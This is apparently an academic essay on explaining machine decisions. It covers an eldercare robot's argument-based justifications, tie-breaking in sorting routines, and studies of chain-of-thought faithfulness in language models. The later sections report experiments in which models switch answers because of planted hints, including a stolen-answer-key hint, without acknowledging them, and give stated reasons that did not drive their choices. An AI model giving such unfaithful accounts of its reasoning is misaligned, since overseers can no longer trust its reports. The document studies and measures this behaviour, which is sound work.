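The answers also differ in what would refute them. Suppose ethicists rejected u7 because it allows any degree of intrusion for a small gain in safety. The robot would still have put warning above charging because warning did better on harm, which is all u7 requires. But its formal answer about the warning, that the warning's ethical consequences are acceptable, would no longer hold. That answer is a justification by its content, whatever Liao and colleagues call it, while the answer about charging is partly an explanation.

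### Two clauses for one preference

The answer about charging cites only u7. If u7 explains why warning beat charging, removing it should change the result of that comparison. It doesn't, because u10 also favours warning. If u10 is removed too, no clause favours either action over the other, so either clause alone is enough for warning to beat charging.

How serious the omission is depends on how the robot tests the clauses of its principle. A program that tests them in order and stops at the first success would reach u7 and never test u10. In that case u7 would determine the choice and u10 would play no part, like the loan officer's dislike of an accent when the repayments were already too high. A program that tests all ten would find that both succeed. Either way, the omission would matter little to the daughter, since both clauses require the same lead on harm. It would matter more to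 an engineer who wanted to change the robot's behaviour, because deleting the cited clause would still leave warning ahead of charging.

Deleting u7 would, however, change the comparison between warning and seeking a task, where the difference is (0, 1, 2, -2, 0, -1, 0). Only u7 ranks warning higher. Clause u10 allows a loss of just one degree on maximising good, and warning is two degrees worse. Without u7, neither action would be preferable to the other, and nothing would attack the argument for either. The argumentation framework would then accept both, although the robot can do only one of them. The choice of warning therefore depended on u7, but the robot cites u7 in the one answer where the clause was not needed.

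### Comparisons that may never have taken place

The framework contains an argument for every pair of actions that a principle rule covers. A sorting routine usually compares fewer pairs. If it finds that warning comes before seeking a task and that seeking a task comes before charging, it doesn't need to compare warning with charging.

A routine could build its ordered list one action at a time, comparing each new action with those already in the list, starting from the front, and inserting it before the first one it beats. If the first three actions to arrive were seeking a task, charging and warning, in that order, charging would go second because it does not beat seeking a task. Warning would go first because it beats seeking a task under u7. The routine would then have placed warning above charging without comparing them.

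If asked why it did not charge, the robot would still cite argument X5, according to which warning rules out charging under u7. This is true of the principle, but in this run the routine never compared warning with charging. It placed charging by comparing it with seeking a task. The framework has an argument for that comparison, X7, but the extension rejects it because warning defeats seeking a task.

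With a different starting order, the routine would have compared warning with charging directly, and X5 would have been an accurate report. The argument alone doesn't show whether the routine made that comparison. A log of each pair the comparison function received, and the clause that decided between them, would show this. Adding the log would be a small change to the program, and it would let the robot choose its arguments from comparisons it had actually made.

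The daughter may not care about any of this. The harm values affected the outcome in both runs, so an answer that refers only to duties is correct in both. A more detailed answer, which refers to clauses and pairs of actions, claims more about how the robot works and can more easily be wrong.

### When the principle favours two actions

In S2, where the battery is low, u9 ranks charging above seeking a task, and u4 ranks them the other way. Suppose these are the robot's only two options.

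The arguments for charging and for seeking a task attack each other, so each is accepted in a different preferred extension. If the robot charges, it can cite u9 in reply to the only objection, which comes from the argument for seeking a task. If it seeks a task, it can cite u4 in reply to the only objection, which comes from the argument for charging. Both justifications are sound, but neither explains the robot's choice, because it could have justified the other action equally well.

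The choice depends on how the routine handles a tie. The routine described above would put whichever action arrived second at the front, since the newcomer beats the action already there. A routine that moved a newcomer forward only if the existing action did not also beat it would favour the one that arrived first. So the robot charges instead of looking for something to do because of the order of a list in its memory. Liao and colleagues recognise that in such cases there is "no ethical justification to choose one over the other", but their definitions give the robot no way to say so. Their explanation of a rejected action applies only when no extension accepts that action, and here each action has an extension of its own.

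*Generating Justifications for Norm-related Agent Decisions* (Kasenberg, Roque and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that does disclose ties. In the test scenario, a robot shops for someone who wants a pair of glasses and a watch, but it can afford only one of them. Its first rule is not to leave the shop with anything it has not bought, and its second is to leave with as many of the objects as it can. The first rule has higher priority, so leaving with more objects can never make up for stealing one.

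The rules are formulas in a temporal logic, a language for statements about what always or eventually happens. The robot counts the objects for which each rule fails and looks for the course of action that violates the rules least. It adds up violations by weight among rules of equal priority, but it never accepts more violation at a higher priority to reduce violation at a lower one. Stealing the watch would fully satisfy the second rule but violate the first once. The robot therefore buys the glasses and leaves the watch, which violates the second rule once.

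When a user asks why something happened, the system first checks whether it did happen and could have been avoided. If so, it constructs an alternative course of action in which the event does not occur and compares it with the actual one by the same rules. When asked why it did not leave with everything, the robot replies that it could have, but would have broken more important rules. The user can then ask how, which rule, and why that would have been worse. When asked why it bought the glasses, the robot replies that it could have avoided buying them and "that would not have broken more important rules". If the user asks, it adds that it would have bought the watch.

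This answer is better than any the eldercare robot could give in a tie, because it shows that the rules did not settle the choice. But it still doesn't explain why the robot took the glasses. The planner had some way of picking between two equally good plans, and the system cannot express it. Kasenberg and colleagues also assume that the robot has found and carried out an optimal plan, so the system does not allow for the alternative having been better. If the robot had made a mistake, its answers would still treat its plan as optimal.

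The researchers tested the answers on 89 people recruited online, who each read five short dialogues. One group saw the full system's answers. A second saw answers with the same content but with the logical formulas barely translated. A third saw brief answers that the researchers had written by hand and that did not spell out the rules. Here, the robot said it bought the glasses "for no rule-related reason". Participants rated on a five-point scale whether they understood what the robot was trying to communicate and how it made decisions, and whether they trusted it to obey norms in a principled way.

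The full system did better than both alternatives on the first two ratings (p = .001 or less in each comparison). On trust it beat the barely translated formulas (p = .004), but its advantage over the brief answers was not quite significant (p = .060). Kasenberg and colleagues still consider their hypotheses about trust confirmed. The ratings measure how well people felt they understood the robot. No one asked them to predict its next decision, which would have tested whether they actually understood it. The study also cannot show how people respond to an admitted tie, because participants rated each system across all five dialogues and the systems differed in much more than that one answer.

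### When the sort and the arguments disagree

In a tie, the arguments at least support whatever the robot does, but one can construct situations in which they do not. In one, three actions have the following values for readiness and for maximising good. Each action also satisfies the duty to minimise harm by one degree, so each gets an argument. Their values for all other duties are zero.

| Action | Maintain readiness | Maximise good |
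|---|---|---|
| a | -1 | 1 |
| b | 0 | 0 |
| c | 2 | -1 |

Action a beats b under both u4 and u5, because it gains one degree of good and loses one of readiness. Action b beats c under u4, because it gains one degree of good and loses two of readiness. Neither preference holds in reverse. Compared with c, a gains two degrees of good and loses three of readiness, so a beats c under u4 and c beats a under u9, as in the tie between seeking a task and charging.

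No extension that meets the usual conditions accepts c. The argument for c needs a to defend it against b, but a also attacks c, so a set containing both would conflict with itself. Action b cannot be accepted either, because a defeats it and only c could defend it against a, but b attacks c. The single preferred extension accepts a.

The routine that scans from the front gives a different result for some starting orders.

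| Order in which the actions arrive | Sorted list |
|---|---|
| a, b, c | c, a, b |
| a, c, b | b, c, a |
| b, a, c | c, a, b |
| b, c, a | a, b, c |
| c, a, b | a, b, c |
| c, b, a | a, b, c |

In the first row, a goes in first, b fails to beat it and goes second, and c beats a and goes to the front. The routine never checks whether c beats b. The robot would perform c, but the framework would have no accepted argument for doing so. It would instead fully defend action a, which the robot did not choose. Any of the three actions can come first, depending only on the order of the list.

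This case also affects the theorem that the accepted actions are exactly the robot's possible choices. In the list c, a, b, each action is preferable to the next under the principle. If that is enough to make the list an ordering, c is a solution but is not accepted in any extension, so the theorem is false. If an ordering requires each action to be preferable to all those after it, the list does not qualify and this example does not refute the theorem, but the theorem no longer describes the sorting routine's output. The two definitions agree if preference is transitive, as the proof assumes, but they can differ with these ten clauses.

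A defender of the robot can reply that its decision tree may never produce such values. The example is invented, and nothing suggests that the robot has ever faced it. In S1 every pair of actions has a clear winner and the preferences form a single chain, so any correct sorting routine agrees with the framework. But that agreement is weak evidence about the process behind the robot's choice. A robot whose whole decision procedure was the instruction "always warn" would issue the same warning in S1, and a framework built from the same matrix and clauses would supply the same four accepted arguments in its defence. The justification would be just as good, since the principle still favours a warning, but it would be entirely false as an explanation of the robot's choice.

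Checking that the outputs match therefore tests whether the robot will be able to justify its choice when it needs to. It doesn't show that the justification describes how the robot made the choice, because two procedures can agree in every situation anyone has checked without sharing a single step. They differ in awkward cases such as ties and cycles, which designers tend to leave out of their examples.

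### Accounts built after the decision

A separate process builds the robot's arguments after the robot has chosen, but that alone is not a defect. Researchers on expert systems, programs that apply specialists' knowledge to problems such as diagnosis, have proposed building explanations this way. Wick and Thompson (1992), in *Reconstructive expert system explanation*, complained that the usual explanation was little more than a trace of the program's detailed steps, which suited the engineers who maintained the system better than the people who used it. In their alternative, a second problem-solving process produces a new account of how one could reach the conclusion. Kühn and Birk (1993), in *Reconstructive Integrated Explanation of Lathe Production Plans*, applied the idea to plans for machining metal parts. Their tool ignores the planner's trace and reconstructs lines of reasoning that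 could justify the plan.

People often explain themselves like this. A doctor who recognised a rash at a glance may list the signs in order for a student, who learns more from the list than from a record of the glance. The list is a faithful explanation if the doctor recognised the rash by those signs, and only a justification if the doctor responded to something else. An explanation produced by a second process is therefore faithful only if that process is tied to what happened in the first.

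The eldercare robot's arguments are more closely tied to its choices than a free reconstruction would be, because they use the same columns and clauses as the sort. If someone alters a duty value or a clause, the choice and the arguments normally change together. A program that reconstructs reasons from its own store of knowledge could cite a consideration that the original program never represented, but the robot cannot. Its arguments go wrong in the steps from the matrix to the choice because they are built without any record of those steps, and the fault lies in that missing record rather than in the idea of explaining by argument.

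The link between justification and choice is much looser in work on *opaque classifiers*, models that sort cases into classes by computations that are hard to interpret. In *Model- and data-agnostic justifications with A Fortiori Case-Based Argumentation*, Peters, Bex and Prakken (2023) defend a classifier's output by comparing the new case with precedents. The comparison is *a fortiori*, meaning that what held in a weaker case must hold all the more in a stronger one. If a bank refused an applicant whose repayments would have taken 45 per cent of her income, it should refuse one whose repayments would take 50 per cent, if nothing else about the second applicant is better. The user sees a graph of arguments in which one side cites a precedent and the other points out differences or cites a precedent for the opposite result.

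The method takes its precedents from the labelled cases used to train the classifier, and it needs no access to the classifier's workings. Labels can conflict, as when the training data contain a stronger case that was approved and a weaker one that was refused. Peters and colleagues modify the method to handle such conflicts better. They also try a version that uses the classifier's own earlier predictions as precedents instead of the labelled cases.

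The 2023 abstract says that the method is meant to explain classifications. The same group's earlier paper, *Justifications Derived from Inconsistent Case Bases*, is more careful. It calls the results justifications, describes the analysis as post hoc, and states that the justifications are "not intended as separate predictions". This description fits the method better. A precedent with the same label shows that the output agrees with a past decision, and a person can assess a similar past case without knowing any machine learning. But the precedent does not show that the classifier responded to the features that the two cases share.

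Replacing the labels with the classifier's earlier predictions makes the account weaker as a justification. Labels that people assigned, though fallible, provide a standard outside the classifier, which its own predictions cannot. If a classifier had always discriminated against one district, its record would contain plenty of precedents for doing it again. The account does describe the classifier's habits better, because it concerns what the classifier does rather than what its trainers wanted, and a stronger case with the opposite result would count against it. Even so, it establishes only that the outputs fit a pattern. The robot's clauses are part of the machinery that produces its choices, so an account that cites them has a much stronger basis for explaining those choices.

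### What lies behind a clause

The robot's account also doesn't explain how the values in the column were produced or where the clause came from. The daughter might accept everything so far and still ask what would have happened if her mother had taken the medication. The tests above cannot be used to answer her, because they change a number in the matrix and she is asking about a different fact about her mother. Only the decision tree connects the two. A value of 1 for warning depends on several perceptions at once, and there may be no change in the world that would lower it without also changing some of the other 41 values.

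The decision tree probably gives her the more useful half of the explanation. "She had refused, and I had already reminded her" mentions things she can check and perhaps correct. If the robot had mistaken a delay for a refusal, its arguments would still follow correctly from the matrix and would not reveal the mistake. Liao and colleagues could extend their framework with rules that derive duty values from perceptions, since a decision tree is already a set of conditional steps. A readable explanation would then need to pick out the perceptions that mattered, but the tests used above on the columns would work equally well on the branches.

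The training cases that u7 covers help justify it, but they don't explain its bound of 1 on harm. The Andersons' program GenEth can list these cases, and they seem the natural thing to show someone who asks why the robot has u7, since in each of them ethicists agreed on a verdict that u7 reproduces. However, GenEth raises a bound only to exclude negative cases, so the bound on harm is there because some lower bound would have let in a case with the wrong verdict. To explain the bound, the robot would have to cite that case. A list of covered cases would give the daughter the impression that ethicists had asked for the bound directly.

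An account can be true even if it stops early. A person who says she took an umbrella because it was raining has explained her choice, even though she hasn't explained the rain or how she came to dislike getting wet. Every explanation stops somewhere, and where it stops should depend on what the listener wants to know. But where the robot's explanations stop depends on which parts of its design Liao and colleagues had translated.

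### Can a machine act for a reason?

A more radical objection is that improving the robot's account would not help, because the robot does not act for any reason that the account could report. The philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser press this point against autonomous weapons. *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons*, a short reply that disputes their argument, summarises it. They argue that even if such weapons made moral decisions as well as humans do, deploying them would be wrong, because they cannot act for the right reasons in matters of life and death. On one theory they consider, taking something as a reason requires an attitude like belief. On another, the consideration must strike the agent as salient when it thinks about the action. They hold that a machine can meet neither requirement. They compare the weapon to a sociopathic soldier,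 who might kill only legitimate targets but is unmoved by what makes them legitimate. They accept that the objection could be outweighed, for example if the machines made far fewer mistakes than people.

The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* starts instead with what engineers would need to build. A useful military robot would have to tell combatants from noncombatants, as human soldiers must. Because it would sometimes make mistakes, it would also have to respond appropriately when people blamed it. It would therefore have to be sensitive to the relevant considerations. Purves and colleagues could accept this and still deny that the robot treats those considerations as reasons, because the soldier in their comparison is sensitive to them too.

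In *Do Robots Act for Reasons?*, the philosopher Constantine Sandis distinguishes the reasons *why* we act from the reasons *for which* we act. If someone oversleeps and misses a lecture, oversleeping is why they missed it, but they did not miss it for that reason. If they go to the doctor because they keep oversleeping, that is the reason for which they go. The harm values are certainly among the reasons why the robot warned the patient. Whether they are also reasons *for which* it warned her depends on whether a machine can take a consideration to favour an action, which is the point in dispute.

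Hooker (2018), in *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical*, sets a weaker requirement. He counts behaviour as action if it can be explained both by its mechanism and by reasons that the agent gives for it. A mosquito's bite and a hiccup have only the first kind of explanation, while holding one's breath to cure a hiccup has both. Hooker imagines a housework robot that leaves the dishes. When asked why, it says that its joints are beginning to rust and that the mechanic who found this at a check-up advised it to avoid water until it has a protective coating. Hooker holds that an owner who can routinely talk to the robot like this may reasonably regard it as an agent, even if he knows its program well enough to deduce everything it does.

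Hooker requires that a machine's reasons be coherent and that it be reasonable to attribute them to the machine, but they need not be good reasons. Suppose that the housework robot left the dishes because its battery was flat, and a separate program then searched the maintenance records for an acceptable reason. The conversation could go exactly as before. Hooker would presumably say that once we know this, it is unreasonable to attribute the reason to the robot. But then whether the reason is genuine depends partly on the mechanism, so explaining the robot's behavior by its reasons is less independent of explaining it by its mechanism than he suggests. The same problem arises with his proposal that engineers might train a neural network "to concoct reasons for its output" and then test those reasons ethically. Such a test would show that the reasons were sound, but not whether the network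 had acted on them.

His conclusion that a truly autonomous machine is an ethical one also needs a strong premise. He argues that an unethical agent's reasons contradict themselves, so its behaviour is not action. For example, someone who lies because it is convenient could not want everyone to do the same, because then no one would believe the lie. But most people would say that the liar acted for a reason, though a bad one. The distinction between operative reasons and good ones depends on people being able to act for bad reasons.

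A machine that chose by constructing and comparing arguments would have the best claim to reasons of its own, since the considerations it reported would be the ones that had led it to act. Liao and colleagues cite a 2018 paper by Baum, Hermanns and Speith as close to their own work because it, too, uses argumentation to connect machine ethics with explanation. Neither approach settles whether a machine can have the attitudes that Purves and colleagues require, but the daughter's question can be answered without settling that. The harm value enters the robot's choice through a clause that counts it in favour of the warning, so it plays the part that a reason plays in a person's decision. An action's position in the list can decide a tie without counting in favour of anything, which makes it like the climber's nerves, a cause that no one would offer as a reason. An account of the robot's choice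 can report either one truthfully, whether or not the robot has reasons of its own.

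## Does the answer hold for agents whose values are learned inside a language model?

The eldercare robot stores its principle as ten rows of numbers, so anyone can delete a row and work out what changes. A large language model has no such table, because it is a neural network that writes text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, computing each token from the text so far and billions of numerical weights set during training. Developers can train a model on a written set of values, and it may then act on them and cite them, but no step in its decision looks up a rule. Whatever it has learned about those values is spread through its weights with everything else it has learned, so retraining it after revising one clause could change much more than the behavior that clause describes.

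Suppose a language model controlled the robot. Before acting, it might write that the patient has refused her medication, that a missed dose could harm her, and that a warning intrudes less than a call to the nurse. Reasoning that a model writes before its answer is called a *chain of thought*. When the daughter asks about the warning afterwards, the model might write nearly the same words as a rationale. Because the model computes each token from the text before it, the chain of thought can influence the choice, but the later rationale cannot. The rationale may still correctly report what influenced the choice, though either text can be unfaithful.

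### Hints that change the answer

Researchers can test whether a chain of thought leaves out a reason that affected the answer by planting such a reason. They ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer. If the model switches to that answer, they check whether its reasoning acknowledges the hint. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran this test in *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025). According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25 per cent of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 per cent.

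Young repeated the test with 498 questions on 12 open-weight reasoning models, which anyone can download and are trained to reason at length before answering. Hints in the text led the models to change their answer to the suggested one in 10,276 cases. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint.

| Hint | What it tells the model | Acknowledged |
|---|---|---|
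| Consistency | It chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| Sycophancy | A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% |
| Metadata | Tags attached to the question give this as the answer | 69.9% |
| Grader | The automatic grading system expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Unethical information | Unauthorised access to the answer key revealed this answer | 79.4% |

The overall rate was 69.7 per cent, with individual models ranging from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent. A model's size only weakly predicted its rate. The models acknowledged a stolen answer key much more often than pressure to agree with an answer they had supposedly given earlier. Young also cites a study of logic puzzles by Cornish and Rogers, in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6 per cent of harmful hints but fewer than 2 per cent of helpful ones.

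These percentages depend heavily on what counts as an acknowledgement. Young's second method searched for telltale phrases and sent unclear cases to a panel of three models. For the professor hint, it gave an acknowledgement rate of 97.3 per cent, compared with 53.9 per cent from the judge. A chain that mentions the professor and then appears to reach the same answer independently passes the phrase search, but the judge's criterion was whether the reasoning depended on the hint. DeepSeek-R1's rate also rose from 39 per cent in the Anthropic test to 74.8 per cent in Young's, which he attributes to more explicit hints, possible changes to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement. He ran each question only once without a hint, so some answers may have changed for unrelated reasons. The exact rates are therefore uncertain, but both studies found many chains that did not acknowledge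 what had apparently changed the answer.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint. Explanations always leave something out, and a hint might work by drawing the model's attention to a consideration that the model then reports. This objection holds only if the reported reasoning contributed to the answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) scores each step by how much it contributes to the model's own final answer. Responses typically contain at least one consequential step when there is no hint, but most contain none when there is one. The objection doesn't apply to those responses, because the steps they report made little difference to the answer.

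People who see only the final answer learn even less. In Young's phrase search, about 87.5 per cent of the chains mentioned the hint, but only about 28.6 per cent of the final answers did. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 per cent and zero. Young suggests that the models suppress the acknowledgement, but the prompt told them to select exactly one answer, and a short reply leaves out most reasons. The gap shows that the final answer is a poor guide to the reason behind it, but it does not show that the models were hiding that reason.

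### Editing the reasoning

Researchers use hint tests to look for reasons missing from a chain. To test whether the reasons in the chain had any effect, they change those reasons, much as the earlier calculations changed the robot's duty values. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) took questions that a model had answered correctly in at least three written steps. They put an error into one step, deleted everything after it and made the model continue from there. The table shows how often Gemma-2-9B-IT, a small Google model, then reached a wrong answer.

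| Questions | Accuracy before any edit | Wrong answers after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| Exam questions in many subjects (MMLU) | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| Hard reasoning puzzles (BIG-Bench Hard) | 57.9% | 40.9% |

Jia and Mu had changed numbers in the school problems and statements in the others, so they also tried the reverse. Errors in statements led to wrong answers in only 6.5 per cent of the school problems, while changed numbers did so in 64.5 per cent of the multi-step arithmetic problems in the hard set. Jia and Mu conclude that the reasoning is decorative on questions that are easy for a model and starts to constrain the answer on hard ones.

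A model may use a reasoning step and still give the same answer after that step is edited. It may have read the error and corrected it. Jia and Mu tried to separate correction from silent bypass, but the share of surviving answers classed as bypass ranged from 4.0 to 89.2 per cent, depending on how they instructed the judging model. The model may also have recovered the answer from other steps. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports that models could still do this after interventions on single important steps. The robot's clauses u7 and u10 backed each other up in the same way.

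A changed answer is also ambiguous, because the model can see the edited text and may just follow it. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, compared text edits with *activation patching*, which changes the numbers a network computes but leaves the visible text alone. In their tasks, the model does a chain of two to six lookups in a list of invented facts and writes down the result of each. For each step, they ran a second version of the task in which that lookup gave a different result, then copied the network's internal numbers for that step from the second run into the original one. If the final answer changed to exactly the one the second version implied, the answer depended on the content of that step.

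When Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane applied patching to Qwen3-4B, the answer changed in 76.9 per cent of cases, compared with 11.3 per cent when they patched a random position. Editing the text changed the answer in 88.2 per cent of cases. Compared item by item, 111 answers changed only under text editing and 14 only under patching. The gap was widest for the shortest chains. They recommend treating scores from text editing as upper bounds on faithfulness. However, some of the gap may come from the patching itself, since even patching the relevant fact in the prompt changed only 83 per cent of the answers.

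Their results also complicate the link between difficulty and how much the written steps matter. In the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, the patching rate fell from 68.4 per cent with two lookups to 29.7 per cent with six, and text editing also showed a fall, whereas in Jia and Mu's tests the written steps mattered more on harder questions. All of these models are small and the lookup tasks are artificial, so we cannot assume that either pattern holds for larger models making moral decisions.

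A chain of reasoning may also determine the decision early and then continue without affecting it. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) calls the later reasoning epiphenomenal. If the robot's model had settled on a warning after its first sentence, the remaining sentences could be an excellent defence of the warning without having influenced it.

### Moral reasons before and after a choice

Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025), in *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, compared the moral reasons that language models give when they reason before deciding with those they give when they decide first and then explain. They wrote 640 dilemmas in which a self-driving car with failed brakes must hit one of two groups. A language model sorted the reasons into 16 types, half of them *consequentialist* (concerned with outcomes) and half *deontological*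 (concerned with duties, rights and fairness).

| Average across models | Reasons first | Decision first |
|---|---|---|
| Balance of reasons, from -1 (all deontological) to 1 (all consequentialist) | 0.052 | 0.230 |
| Preference for saving the larger group, from 0 to 1 | 0.792 | 0.641 |

Models cited outcomes more often when they gave their reasons after a decision than when they reasoned before it. Samway and colleagues describe the reasoning before a decision as mostly deontological, but their own average for it is slightly consequentialist. Their results support the shift between the two conditions better than they support that description.

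The two conditions are separate runs that often led to different decisions, and no model explained the same decision twice. The shift therefore does not show that a model acts on duty and then defends itself by the consequences. Models that decided first were less likely to save the larger group, yet they cited outcomes more. These two results are not necessarily inconsistent, because the consequentialist reasons include future contributions to society, which could favour one doctor over five criminals.

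Samway and colleagues have better evidence, which comes from comparing models' reasons with their choices. Across models, how often a model saved the larger group generally correlated more strongly with the types of reason it gave before deciding than with the types it gave afterwards. They suggest that reasoning written beforehand is more faithful, but acknowledge that they cannot establish causation. Something else could produce both the reasons and the choices.

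*Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (Freedman and Toni, 2026) comes closer to testing the kind of decision the robot makes. In one setting, a model chooses between two drugs, each rated low, medium or high for efficacy, adherence, safety and durability. Each drug is better than the other in at least one respect. The model must give its choice and then the attribute that mattered most, for example "A. Safety." Freedman and Toni tested four model families, each in versions with and without extended reasoning.

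To find out which attribute drove the choices, they fitted a statistical model to each language model's earlier decisions:

log-odds of choosing A = β₀ + the sum of βf × df over the four attributes

Here df is A's level on attribute f minus B's, and βf is how strongly the language model responded to differences in f. The driver is defined as the attribute whose product βf × df most favours the predicted choice. These differences play the same role as the differences between columns of the robot's action matrix, but with weights instead of clauses.

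The formula predicted 80.4 per cent of choices in new problems, while the attribute that the model named matched the driver in 61.0 per cent. The second figure may understate how faithful the models are. When the formula predicts the wrong choice, its driver favours the option that the model rejected, so a sensible answer about the actual choice cannot match it. This could account for up to half of the mismatches. Others were close calls. When the comparison was based on the actual choice, the named attribute and the driver disagreed in 42.0 per cent of the problems where the two leading attributes were closest and 11.0 per cent of those where they were furthest apart.

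Freedman and Toni then took 314 mismatches and removed the information about one attribute at a time. Removing the driver changed the choice in 59.2 per cent of cases, compared with 36.0 per cent for the attribute the model had named. A person who asked one of these models for its main reason would therefore often get a reason that made some difference, but not the most important one.

### Prediction, rationale and explanation

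A model can do well on one of these tests and badly on another, so it matters what each result is evidence for. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (Wang, 2026) distinguishes three achievements that researchers tend to conflate. The paper is about language models that account for *people's* decisions, for example by predicting which gambles someone will take and offering reasons such as a dislike of losses. The last column of the table adapts the distinctions to a model that accounts for its own choices.

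| Claim | Evidence in Wang's case | Evidence for a model's own choice |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | The model forecasts what people will choose in new cases | The account forecasts what the model will choose in new cases |
| Rationale | Readers find the reasons coherent and plausible | The same |
| Explanation | Evidence ties the account to what produced the person's decision | Changing the cited reason changes the choice as the account implies |

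A system that predicts well and then attaches a persuasive story satisfies the first two claims but not the third. Wang therefore asks anyone who claims to have an explanation to specify what it is supposed to track, such as a person's attention or aversion to loss. The evidence must suit that target and rule out weaker alternatives that would look equally good, such as a narrator that sees the choice and writes a plausible reason for it. The claim must also go no further than the tasks and populations tested. To test whether loss aversion explains a gamble, for instance, a researcher could present the same outcomes as gains instead of losses and check whether the choice changes as predicted.

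All four demands carry over to an agent's own decisions. Excluding a narrator is especially important, because a language model asked about its past choice can always act as one. Wang's scepticism about explaining human decisions carries over less directly. A model's account of a person's choice has to match what happened in the person, so it could be wrong even if it perfectly reported the model's own computation. When the model itself made the choice, its computation is what the account should describe. Researchers can also rerun a model, edit its reasoning and patch its internal numbers, which they can't do with a human gambler. This makes claims about a model's own reasons easier to test, though even a fluent rationale still needs testing.

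By this standard, Freedman and Toni's formula predicts well, and the removal tests support the claim that its drivers matter. But these results do not show that a language model computes a weighted sum. The Andersons found that linear weights cannot capture the interactions between the robot's duties, which is a reason for caution, although Freedman and Toni got similar results with two alternative formulas.

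### Letting the arguments make the decision

One can make a model's decision depend on its reasons, instead of asking whether the two match. *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification* (Freedman, Dejl and colleagues, 2024) does this for judging whether a claim is true. A language model writes one argument for the claim and one against it, and can add further arguments for and against those. It then gives each argument a score from 0 to 1. A fixed formula combines the scores into a strength for the claim, and the system returns "true" if the strength is above 0.5.

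With one supporting argument of strength s, one attacking argument of strength a, and a starting score b for the claim, the formula is:

- if s is greater than a, strength = b + (1 - b) × (s - a);
- if a is greater than s, strength = b - b × (a - s);
- if they are equal, strength = b.

One example is the claim that Kepler's works were once banned in Spain. The supporting argument, that his works were controversial, scores 0.85, and the attacking argument, that precise records are lacking, scores 0.70. From a neutral starting score of 0.5, the claim's final strength is 0.575, so the system would classify it as true. If a user objects that controversy is weak evidence of a ban and lowers the supporting score to 0.60, the strength falls to 0.45 and the verdict changes.

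The arguments and scores are therefore part of the decision procedure, as in the agent Atkinson and colleagues describe. Someone who asks why the system returned "true" can see exactly what the formula used. Freedman and colleagues also prove that raising the score of an argument for a claim never lowers the claim's strength, and that raising the score of an argument against the claim never increases its strength, whereas a chain of thought offers no such guarantee.

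The verdict also depends on the claim's starting score, which can be neutral or estimated by the model. The published strength for the Kepler claim is 0.75, which the formula gives for a starting score of about 0.71. With that starting score, the user's objection would lower the strength only to about 0.64, and the verdict would remain "true". The model's initial confidence in the claim, for which it has given no argument, would outweigh the balance of the arguments.

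This matters for accuracy too. The table compares the methods on three sets of claims that test common misconceptions, multi-step reasoning and medical knowledge. The last two columns show results with one argument on each side.

| Claims and model | Direct answer | Chain of thought | Stated confidence | Arguments, neutral start | Arguments, estimated start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulClaim, GPT-4o mini | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.81 |
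| StrategyClaim, GPT-4o mini | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| MedClaim, GPT-4o mini | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.71 |
| MedClaim, GPT-4o | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.83 |

Freedman and colleagues conclude that their method performs about as well as chain of thought. That holds for the version with an estimated starting score, but asking the model for its confidence without any arguments gives almost the same results. When the answer depends only on the arguments, accuracy is 5 to 11 percentage points below chain of thought. The version that explains its answers most completely is therefore less accurate, at least with these models.

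Dejl, Williams and Toni (2026) later extended the approach to decision support more generally in *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs*. *Argumentative Human-AI Decision-Making* (2026) cites related systems such as MArgE, which combines arguments from several language models, and ArgMed-Agents, which uses argument schemes for clinical decisions.

The formula guarantees only that the verdict follows from the scores. The model still writes and scores the arguments, and it may score an argument highly because it already favours the conclusion. A rationalisation could then affect the decision through its score. The robot's duty values also came from outside its arguments, but they came from a readable decision tree rather than a neural network. Researchers could test the scores by replacing a strong argument with a weak one on the same side. If the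 score stayed the same, the argument's content would not explain it.

Freedman and Toni studied a case where such scores only describe a decision. They asked each model, in a fresh conversation, to score how decisive each attribute was, and added up the scores for and against each option. The results were more repeatable than the models' direct answers. But the highest-scoring attribute matched the driver in only 61.3 per cent of cases, almost exactly as often as the attribute the model had named. The scores would have been part of the explanation if the drug had been chosen by adding them up, but the model had chosen it directly, so they were another rationale to test.

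## What do justifications do to people's understanding and trust?

A rationale can convince people even if it played no part in the decision. Liao and colleagues based their preference for justifications on *The Impact of Explanation Facilities on User Acceptance of Expert Systems Advice* (Ye and Johnson, 1995), a laboratory study in which twenty practising auditors evaluated the output of a simulated diagnostic system. The system offered trace, justification and strategy explanations. Suppose such a system concludes that a client has set aside too little money for unpaid bills. A trace would list the figures and rules the system used, a justification would explain why a rise in overdue invoices makes losses likely, and a strategy explanation might describe how the system rules out clerical errors first.

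Ye and Johnson found that explanations made the system's conclusions more acceptable to the auditors, and that justifications changed the auditors' beliefs most. They expected the same in other fields where decisions are consequential, depend on judgement and are hard to check. Eldercare is arguably such a field, so the result may well carry over to the robot. But listeners in such fields are also the least likely to notice when a convincing justification supports a bad decision. Greater acceptance is an improvement only if people accept good advice more readily than bad, and a change in belief doesn't show that they do. Twenty auditors are also too few to rank three types of explanation with much confidence.

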